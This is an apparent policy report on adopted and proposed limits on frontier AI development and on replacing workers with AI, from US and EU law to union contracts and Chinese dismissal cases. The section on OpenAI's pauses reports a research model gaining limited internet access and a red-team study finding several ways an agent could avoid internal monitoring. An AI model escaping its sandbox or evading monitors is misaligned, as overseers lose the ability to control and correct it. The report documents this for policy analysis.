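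Someone who becomes afraid for their job may therefore want employers to automate less, AI companies to improve their models more slowly, or both. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read a story about job losses, a story about the Hugging Face break-in, or no story. All three groups would then rate their support for a cap on training compute, an automation ban and free retraining. If the story about job losses raised support for the compute cap as much as for the automation ban, fear for jobs would be a source of public support for both kinds of restraint. If it raised support only for the ban, people who want to slow AI capability could not count on that fear to build support.

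The experiments also give little evidence of what people would pay for restraint. *Automation and AI Research Project*, by Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, describes a survey experiment that would help. A company introduces a new technology, and the price of its product stays at 600 or falls to 480 or 300. The number of low-skilled workers falls from 200,000 to 150,000 or 50,000, while the number of high-skilled workers may rise. Respondents say whether they would make the same decision as the company, then rate policies that include retraining, a tax on companies that replace workers, and paying to retain displaced workers. Varying prices and job losses separately would show how many lost jobs people accept in return for cheaper products.

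These results also don't show how long a change of mind lasts. Arntz and colleagues contacted their American participants again after four weeks but could not tell whether the reassurance still had an effect, partly because something else may have influenced the comparison group in the meantime. Whether fear of AI would change votes is also uncertain. Battiston and colleagues cite research by Borwein and others in which automation and AI did not increase support for candidates who promise to protect workers the way moving jobs abroad did.

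## Which limits on frontier development have been adopted?

As of early December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union (EU) limits how fast a company may improve its AI models. The binding rules mostly make developers disclose how they manage risks or test their models. Governments have some power to stop a release, but the pauses in training so far have been voluntary. The table orders the limits by how much they slow development, from least to most.

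| Limit | In force | Voluntary | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California and EU rules; New York's start in January 2027 | Some company reports on safety | Federal transparency reports |
| Testing | EU rules for the most capable models | Previews for the US government; outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Mandatory federal or independent testing |
| Power to block a release | EU power to withdraw a model; US export controls | OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request | Federal approval before release |
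| Pause or speed limit | None on training; some local halts to data-centre building | OpenAI's two pauses | Federal limits on capability growth; a national data-centre moratorium |
| Ban | None | None | A ban on superintelligence |

### Disclosure and testing laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents.

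These laws don't limit how fast a developer can improve its models. But California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, so a company whose framework promises to stop training at a certain level of danger could be fined for continuing. The company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus, in American states and abroad, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, which goes further, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must normally test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the EU law and uses its compute thresholds, but the company's main safety policy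 does not depend on those thresholds.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. The developer would lose customers but could still use the model for research in California. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. This delay affects deployment more than frontier development.

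### The White House decides who gets a model

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may help the government choose those partners.

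The review of AI models under President Trump's executive order is voluntary, and the order gives officials no authority to create a mandatory licence. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that an earlier version had a 90-day review. The White House postponed the signing over concerns about American competitiveness and shortened the review to 30 days.

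Even if every developer took part, the review would barely affect the pace of improvement. Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months. A 30-day review delays each release by a month, but customers still get a new model every three months. During the review, the developer can use the model in its own research.

The administration soon went beyond this scheme. The Commerce Department issued an export-control order that forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, because of their hacking abilities, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). Officials then asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners, according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied but said government vetting of customers should not become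 the norm.

In July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the latest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases, according to a copy of the CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The restrictions on Anthropic did not last, and in November the company made a newer model, Fable 5.2, generally available.

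These cases show that the US government can hold back a frontier model without a new law, and that its decisions are hard to predict. The administration finalised its testing framework on 3 August but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the threshold for covered models and the list of trusted partners remained secret, so a smaller developer could not tell whether its next model would need a review.

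### A "morally binding" accord

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. They promised internal controls, staff with enough power to oversee their models, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it has no enforcement mechanism.

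The companies have since agreed on dates. By 31 December, each should form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

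None of these promises limits training. If an auditor found a fault that took months to repair, the company could continue training in the meantime, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring the auditor.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice paused part of its own frontier work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) attributes the first pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy.

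Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It restarted them as it secured them. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Other kinds of research could continue.

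OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold when the company published the statement, and it gave no restart date. It wanted to run smaller experiments first to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Because restarting the run depended on the results of safety work, the hold was closer to what Amodei proposes than a fixed-length pause would be.

The new safeguards may slow research for longer than the pause did. Automated monitors now examine what models do in training and tests, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious kind of alert, the company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

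OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, though the figure varies widely. With a fixed supply of chips, a task that used 100 units of compute would need 120, so the company could run about 17% fewer such tasks. Faster chips or monitoring that uses less compute would reduce that loss. The monitors can also miss problems because, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has acknowledged, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its motives.

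The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes it to a research model gaining limited internet access. This time, the company stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

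The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, they would have gained less than a month for safety work, compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Competitors were also free to continue. In August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held, and cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

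### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", including offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six people from METR. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

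OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). A delay could matter if a report warned about a model OpenAI was about to release.

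In an earlier test, two outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had deep access to OpenAI and spent three weeks testing the system that monitors its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid that monitoring. The researchers also found that reinforcement-learning runs were unmonitored when the testing began. OpenAI's August statement described frontier reinforcement-learning runs as a focus of its earlier monitoring, but the two accounts may refer to different systems.

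By 18 August, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as a model called Sol. Outside evaluators can point out gaps in such safeguards but cannot order a company to close them or to stop training until it does.

### Which bills could slow capability growth?

Members of Congress have proposed stronger limits, but none of the proposals below is law.

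| Proposal | Main power | Could it slow capability growth? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent checks; power to block dangerous models | Only if the government blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before release | Indirectly, by delaying sales |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators; limits on capability growth | Yes, directly |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal evaluation programme | Indirectly, by delaying deployment |
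| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban on superintelligence; new federal agency | Yes, once models approach the forbidden level |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Power to block a model after proving imminent catastrophic risk in court | Rarely |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would have required large developers to commission independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that they took it from a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would also have required disclosure of AI-related mass layoffs and blocked state laws about model development for three years.

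Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, supported the July bill. In an endorsement published by Capitol Releases, he argued that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules and that accountable, competing verifiers would work better. Verifiers can update their tests faster than Congress can amend a law. But companies might choose the verifier that causes them the least trouble, unless the regulator checks the verifiers.

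Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Trahan's version is the least prescriptive because it has no binding federal safety standards.

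Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. It would turn the kind of control the White House exercised over GPT-5.6 into a formal licensing system. A developer could keep training its next model while waiting for approval, so the bill would slow adoption more than capability. But long delays would also reduce the revenue available for research.

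The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of improvement. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have since published a discussion draft. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them.

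Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could make developers limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also limit the inputs to development, such as compute. If developers would otherwise quadruple their training compute each year, and the center allowed them only to double it, they would take four years instead of two to reach 16 times the original amount. More efficient training methods would offset some of the delay, so a limit on compute alone would probably need tightening.

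The center could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would be a much stronger restraint than the temporary wait in Amodei's November outline.

The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028. OpenAI thinks AI may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028.

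Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September they pressed congressional leaders for a vote and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Their bill would put the programme in the Department of Energy and fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without complying. A slow evaluation could delay deployment, but the bill would not cap the speed of research.

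Solender also describes a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require a "kill switch" that a person can activate. The switch might help staff stop a model that was already causing harm, but it would not slow development of the next one.

The proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is the only outright ban among these bills. They unveiled it on 23 September, and it would also create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, Cappelletti reports. A ban leaves companies free to move quickly until they approach the forbidden level, so its effect on current development depends on where officials set that level and whether they can recognise a dangerous system before a company finishes training it. A limit with a wide safety margin could start to slow development much earlier.

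Anthropic circulated its own draft AI safety bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to prove for a model whose dangers nobody has tested in the outside world. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording after criticism from safety advocates, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill* (2026).

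About six weeks later, Amodei published the outline that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A law based on that outline could slow capability growth, though not by much at first.

### Halting data centres

Some local governments have temporarily stopped data-centre construction. St. Charles, Missouri, for example, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a secretive project near the wells that supply their drinking water. In early 2026, legislators in states including New York and Georgia introduced bills for statewide moratoria. Their main concerns were electricity costs, the power grid and water. Senator Sanders' proposed national moratorium is unusual because it is also meant to make Congress regulate AI safety and protect jobs.

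A local moratorium slows AI only if the developer cannot get the same computing power elsewhere. Suppose a company has 30 data centres of equal capacity and plans to open ten more next year. One town blocks a project, and the replacement opens six months late in another state. For those six months, the company has 39 data centres instead of 40, or 2.5% less compute than planned. The effect would be larger if many places blocked projects at once, or if a state with many planned projects, such as Virginia, imposed a moratorium.

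The company would then have to decide where to use fewer chips. The moratorium would slow job replacement more than capability growth if the company served fewer customers to protect its research, but would slow capability growth more if it cut back on training to keep its customers. Local officials who want to save water and workers whose jobs may depend on that choice have no say in it.

### International promises

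Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A company could therefore sign it without changing its training plans.

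The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. The absence of the two governments matters most, since American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Google and Meta had accepted voluntary audits at home by joining the White House accord in September. The Paris Call does not provide a way to decide when and how development should slow or stop. OpenAI has promised to go further and push for compatible international approaches to that decision.

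On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the appeal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Governments have no such treaty to sign yet, and Guterres cannot compel them to write one.

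## Which limits on replacing workers have been adopted?

Some limits on replacing workers are outright bans, though no government has yet banned frontier AI development. As of late 2026, seven US states prohibit AI from acting as a therapist, and a union contract keeps fully automated machinery out of container ports from Maine to Texas. But these strict limits protect small groups of workers. Rules that apply to employers in general mostly require them to report AI-related layoffs or wait a few weeks before carrying them out.

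| Measure, from weak to strong | Examples in force | What employers may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | New York and Connecticut; California has passed a law | Replace anyone |
| Notice and consultation | 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in the US; consultation in the EU | Replace workers after the wait |
| Staffing mandate | Human review of some health insurance decisions | Cut staff above the minimum |
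| Automation tax | None on replacing workers; South Korea cut a tax break in 2017 | Replace anyone |
| Occupational ban | Therapy in seven states; community college teaching in Illinois | Use AI to assist staff |
| Ban on dismissal | No general ban; Chinese rulings in individual cases | Dismiss workers by another legal route, or pay compensation |

### Reporting AI-related layoffs

Large American employers must warn staff and officials before a mass layoff. New York added a question about AI to its warning form in March 2025. TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are* explains that employers tick a box if the cuts are due to "technological innovation or automation", then specify whether the technology is AI.

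In the first year that New York's layoff notices included a checkbox for automation, none of the more than 160 companies that filed ticked it. All gave other reasons, such as economic conditions, bankruptcy or relocation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). If there had been even a 5% chance that automation contributed to each company's layoffs, and all had reported honestly, the chance of no company ticking the box would be less than 1 in 3,000. So either automation played a part in very few of these layoffs, or employers did not report it.

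Employers have reasons not to report that AI replaced workers. New York changed its form but not the underlying statute, which leaves employers unsure whether they must answer and whether AI must be the main cause or just one of several. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) quotes Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, who predicts that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A company that credits AI in public to look modern also gains nothing by telling a labour department.

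Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut law has required employers filing a layoff notice to disclose whether the cuts are related to AI or another technological change, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Another firm, Ogletree Deakins, notes that the requirement applies to notices under the federal WARN Act, which covers employers with at least 100 workers.

California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September, requires much more detail. If AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must report how many jobs the technology replaces, their occupations and locations, the functions to be automated and the type of technology. The state will publish quarterly totals. Giella says the law starts in July 2027, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) sets no date, and most California laws take effect on the following 1 January.

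The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, which was much stronger when it began. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows how legislators removed nearly everything that might have slowed replacement:

| Provision | Early draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 90 days | 60 days, as before |
| Layoffs covered | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 50 workers within 30 days, at a site with at least 75 |
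| First claim on the employer's other vacancies | Yes, at employers with more than 100 workers | No |
| Protection from dismissal without good cause during the notice period | Yes | No |
| Notice when an employer stops hiring for a role because of AI | Yes | No, but the state must study the subject by January 2028 |

The early draft would have required a company with 80 employees to give notice if it automated 30 jobs in a month, but the final law does not. The loss of the hiring notice matters more, because the best evidence so far of AI's effect on employment concerns young people whom companies never hired.

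New York's AI Labor Information Act would require publicly traded companies, and businesses with more than 50 employees, to report every year on jobs and hours lost to AI, jobs AI created, and vacancies left unfilled because of it. The bill passed the legislature, and in August its sponsors and several unions urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

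### Six bills in Congress

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* reviews six bills that members introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 to measure or address AI's effects on workers. The bills focus mainly on better data and more training, neither of which would stop an employer from replacing workers.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, by Democratic Senator Mark Warner and Republican Senator Josh Hawley, would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. Three House members, from both parties, introduced a version in June 2026.

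Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator John Hickenlooper back the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub and track how workers move between affected jobs. Companies could choose whether to share data on their adoption of AI, but would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a July hearing on the bill at which expert witnesses largely played down fears of mass unemployment. One of them, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, said the figures for young workers suggested that employers were hiring fewer people, not dismissing more, and that this decline may partly predate the main generative AI models.

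Members of Congress who disagree about whether AI threatens jobs can all vote for better statistics, which helps explain the support from both parties. But GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Suppose AI lets 80 people do the work of 100, but a company keeps all 100 until its sales fall and then dismisses 20. It could truthfully blame either AI or the weak market. Even with perfect data, Congress would only learn that it needed to act, and passing a law would take more time.

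### Notice and consultation

A notice period delays replacement only once and briefly. If an employer saves $50,000 a year by automating a job, 60 days' notice costs it about $8,200 in savings. Hardly any employer would keep the worker permanently to avoid that cost. The worker gets two months' pay and a head start on finding another job.

European employers must consult workers as well as give notice, which makes replacement slower and more expensive but does not prevent it. The EU's directive on collective redundancies requires employers to discuss ways to avoid or reduce large layoffs with workers' representatives, with the aim of reaching an agreement. Works councils, the elected bodies that represent a company's staff, have the most power in Germany. They can block software that can monitor employees, including many AI tools, until they and the employer agree on its use. When a company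 reorganises, they can also demand a "social plan" with severance pay. If talks fail, a conciliation board can impose the plan, but it cannot forbid the reorganisation.

A pending New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, would give affected workers a 90-day transition with continued work, equivalent pay or retraining. National Law Review reports that employers that broke the rules could lose state subsidies for five years and be fined up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations. The bill covers businesses with at least 50 full-time employees and mentions a threshold of 25% of total workforce time within a year. If courts applied that threshold to eliminated jobs as well as reduced hours, a company that automated 20% of its remaining work each year could cut almost half its staff in three years without triggering the law.

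### Requiring a human

In 2024, California passed a law requiring human judgement in sensitive decisions that involve algorithms, and a politically diverse group of states has followed with similar laws, according to Brookings. These laws cover decisions such as whether a health insurer must pay for treatment. Their main purpose is to protect patients and citizens, but Brookings notes that they also slow automation.

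The fight over driverless lorries has been more openly about jobs. In 2023, California's legislature voted by large majorities to require a trained human in autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters, the union that represents many lorry drivers, campaigned for the bill, saying it would protect both road safety and jobs. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that the state's motor vehicle department could already regulate the vehicles, but he asked his labour agency to recommend ways to reduce the effect on jobs. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

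California did not then allow companies to test heavy lorries without a driver, so the vetoes did not lead to driverless lorries on the road. But they left the decision with a regulator who could permit the lorries once satisfied that they were safe, which is when drivers would most need protection. In New York, opponents of driverless taxis only had to defend existing rules. In January 2026 Hochul proposed allowing the taxis outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan a month later, when it became clear that the legislature would not support it.

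### Firemen on trains without a fire

From the early 1900s, American railway unions persuaded states to pass "full-crew" laws, which set a minimum number of workers on each train. A 1907 Arkansas law required six on long freight trains: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. Railway work was extremely dangerous, and the unions presented the laws as safety measures. About 20 states had full-crew laws by the First World War. The railways objected that they were paying for unnecessary workers, but the US Supreme Court upheld the Arkansas law in 1911.

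The fireman's main task was to tend the fire that heated a steam engine's boiler. Diesel locomotives have no such fire, but in 1937, when they were still rare, the railways agreed under threat of a strike to keep a fireman on most of them. Diesels replaced steam almost completely over the next two decades, which made this small concession one of the most expensive work rules in the country. The union argued that the fireman was still useful as a lookout and could take over if the engineer fell ill.

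In 1959, the railways began campaigning against "featherbedding", or paying people for unneeded work. They claimed that outdated work rules cost them about $500 million a year, which the unions disputed. In 1963, Congress averted a national strike by imposing arbitration. The arbitrators allowed railways to eliminate about 90% of firemen's posts on freight trains and in rail yards. Firemen with at least ten years' service could generally keep their jobs until they left or retired, while the most recent recruits could receive severance pay instead. Roughly 18,000 posts disappeared in about two years.

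State laws took longer to remove. Voters in California repealed theirs in 1964 and voters in Washington in 1966, after campaigns backed by the railways. In Arkansas, a federal court found that the extra workers made no substantial difference to safety, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 1968, holding that legislators, not judges, should weigh safety against cost. In 1972, 35 years after the diesel agreement, the railways and the main union agreed to phase out most of the remaining firemen's jobs as workers left or retired.

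The mandates slowed replacement by decades, and many firemen finished their careers in the job. Customers and the railways paid for this while the railways were losing much of their freight to lorries. The rules also stayed in force for a generation after their original purpose had gone, because no law or contract had set a date for ending them. Guerreiro and colleagues advise governments to commit in advance to ending a robot tax so that it does not outlast its purpose in the same way.

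Crew laws have since returned. After a freight train carrying chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the state required at least two people on freight trains, although the derailed train had a crew of three. The Federal Railroad Administration adopted a national two-person rule in 2024, with exceptions, and again cited safety. When it first proposed such a rule in 2016, it conceded that it lacked reliable statistics to show whether one-person crews were safer or less safe than larger ones.

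### Contracts on the docks and in Hollywood

The strictest limits on automation in American ports come from a union contract. In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike, closing ports on the East and Gulf coasts for three days. Their new contract, which runs until September 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment. Employers may introduce semi-automated cranes if they accept job protections, which reportedly include at least one worker for each additional crane. Under this rule, 12 new cranes would require at least 12 workers, even if three people could supervise them all remotely.

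The dockworkers' union could stop a large share of the country's trade, and Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly supported its resistance to automation. The union therefore did not have to present its demand as a safety measure. Few office workers have comparable leverage.

West Coast dockworkers made the opposite bargain in 1960. They gave up many restrictive work rules. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for benefits such as early retirement and promised that fully registered workers would not lose their jobs to mechanisation. Temporary workers had much less protection. Later contracts gave employers explicit rights to automate, and some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach now move containers with driverless vehicles. The contrast with the East Coast suggests that contracts affect how fast ports automate, though land prices and cargo volume matter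 too.

Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract limiting the use of AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Brookings calls it the most famous of the few union agreements that protect creative work from AI. Studios could not treat AI output as a writer's work or use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Writers could use AI with the studio's consent, but the studio could not require them to. The contract also set minimum staffing for most television series, from three writers for short seasons to six for long ones.

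Actors won different terms later that year. Studios had to get an actor's consent before creating a digital replica, and pay for its use. They could still create entirely synthetic performers. If they did so instead of hiring an actor, they had to notify the union and bargain with it, but the union could not veto the decision.

These contracts could stop a studio from giving script work to a chatbot, but not from making fewer shows. The Writers Guild of America West reported that television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season, as studios cut production after years of rapid growth and the strike interrupted work. The contracts expired in mid-2026, after less than three years. Frequent renegotiation lets a union update its terms as AI improves, but the union needs enough bargaining power each time to keep what it won.

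### Taxes that remain proposals

Bill Gates proposed a robot tax almost ten years ago. According to Brookings, he wanted to slow automation and raise money for retraining without discouraging the productive use of machines. The European Parliament rejected the idea in February 2017. Later that year, South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although it was not a new tax. Reducing a tax break also makes machines more expensive for companies, but it is politically easier to defend than a new tax.

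New York legislators have introduced several bills that would tax companies for replacing workers or deny subsidies to companies that do, according to Brookings. None is in force, and neither is Casar's proposed federal tax on AI. If only one state taxed replacement, companies would have a reason to move the work elsewhere.

### Occupations closed to AI

Bans by occupation have spread fastest in therapy. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, after a nearly unanimous vote in its legislature, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Quartz (2026) reports that Nevada can impose fines of up to $15,000 per violation, while Utah chose disclosure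 rules instead of a ban.

Supporters mainly argued that chatbots endanger patients. The state's professional regulator, IDFPR (2025), cited a news report of a therapy chatbot that advised a fictional former addict to take "a small hit of meth". But the regulator had worked on the law with the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include therapists. MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025) quotes a state press release that lists protecting thousands of providers' jobs as the law's second purpose.

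As long as chatbots seem unsafe, legislators do not have to choose between the two purposes, which makes the bans easy to pass.

The bans are also easy to fit into existing law. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) notes that they rely largely on states' authority to license mental health professionals. A state that already forbids unlicensed people to practise therapy only needs to extend the rule to machines. Programmers, whose protection had the most support in The Argument's poll, have no such licence and would be much harder to protect this way.

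Even this kind of ban can fail, as it did in California. Ibarra's *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (2026) reports that Senator Steve Padilla's SB 903 would have let AI support clinicians and handle administration but not practise psychotherapy. The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed it but signed another bill, AB 1979.

Illinois also prohibits replacing community college faculty with AI, and California law defines such faculty as human, Brookings reports. Bills in New York, Maine, Texas, Connecticut and other states would protect occupations ranging from media workers to commercial lorry drivers. Other laws restrict only job titles. Oregon, for instance, bars companies from advertising AI as a nurse. Such a law keeps customers from being misled, but a hospital could still give the software some of a nurse's tasks under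 another name.

A ban on AI therapy stops a clinic from replacing its therapists with a chatbot, but the clinic may still need fewer therapists. Suppose each of 100 therapists spends 30 hours a week with patients and 10 on paperwork, and AI halves the paperwork. Each can now see patients for 35 hours, so 86 therapists can do what 100 did. With long waiting lists, the clinic would probably keep all 100 and treat more people. If demand were flat, it could cut 14 posts without breaking the law. Patients may also turn to a general-purpose chatbot that nobody markets as a therapist, which would reduce demand for human therapists even where the ban is strict.

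### Dismissals before Chinese courts

Labour tribunals and courts in China have gone furthest in rejecting AI as a reason to dismiss someone. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published a model case about a man who collected map data by hand until his company automated the work and dismissed him. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if the "objective circumstances" on which it was based change significantly and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The company argued that AI was such a change. The arbitrators disagreed because the company had chosen to adopt AI and could not pass the normal risks of that choice on to its employee.

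A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion in a case reported in 2026. A technology company had automated much of a quality-assurance worker's job and offered him a lower position with a 40% pay cut. He refused, and the company dismissed him. The court found the dismissal unlawful and did not consider the offer a reasonable alternative.

Employers in China still have ways to replace workers with AI, although headlines about these cases suggested that the country had forbidden it. Lawful severance is normally one month's pay for each year of service. Compensation for unlawful dismissal is usually twice that, unless the worker asks for the job back and can still do it. A worker with ten years' service and a salary of 20,000 yuan a month would receive 400,000 yuan for unlawful dismissal instead of 200,000. If AI does the work for almost nothing, the company recovers the extra 200,000 yuan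 in about ten months of saved salary.

Chinese law also treats large layoffs differently from individual dismissals. It expressly allows an employer to lay off at least 20 people, or 10% of its workforce, because of major technological innovation if it still needs to cut jobs after changing employment contracts. The employer must explain its plans to the union or all staff 30 days ahead, consider their views and report to the authorities. A company that automates one job may therefore have a weaker legal case than one that automates a whole department.

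## How likely is each kind of restraint?

Over the next two years, more state laws and union contracts will probably set narrow limits on replacing workers, but a general limit on automation is very unlikely. Frontier developers will probably face more testing and disclosure rules, but Congress is unlikely to slow capability growth unless a serious incident prompts it to.

### How much do voters care?

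In early 2026, Blue Rose Research ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues by importance, although AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. It may rank higher now, after the Hugging Face break-in and November's surge in AI-related layoffs. But in The Argument's poll in early summer, only 6% of voters named AI among their top two issues. Voters in the November midterms were most concerned about the economy, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues* (Knox, 2026).

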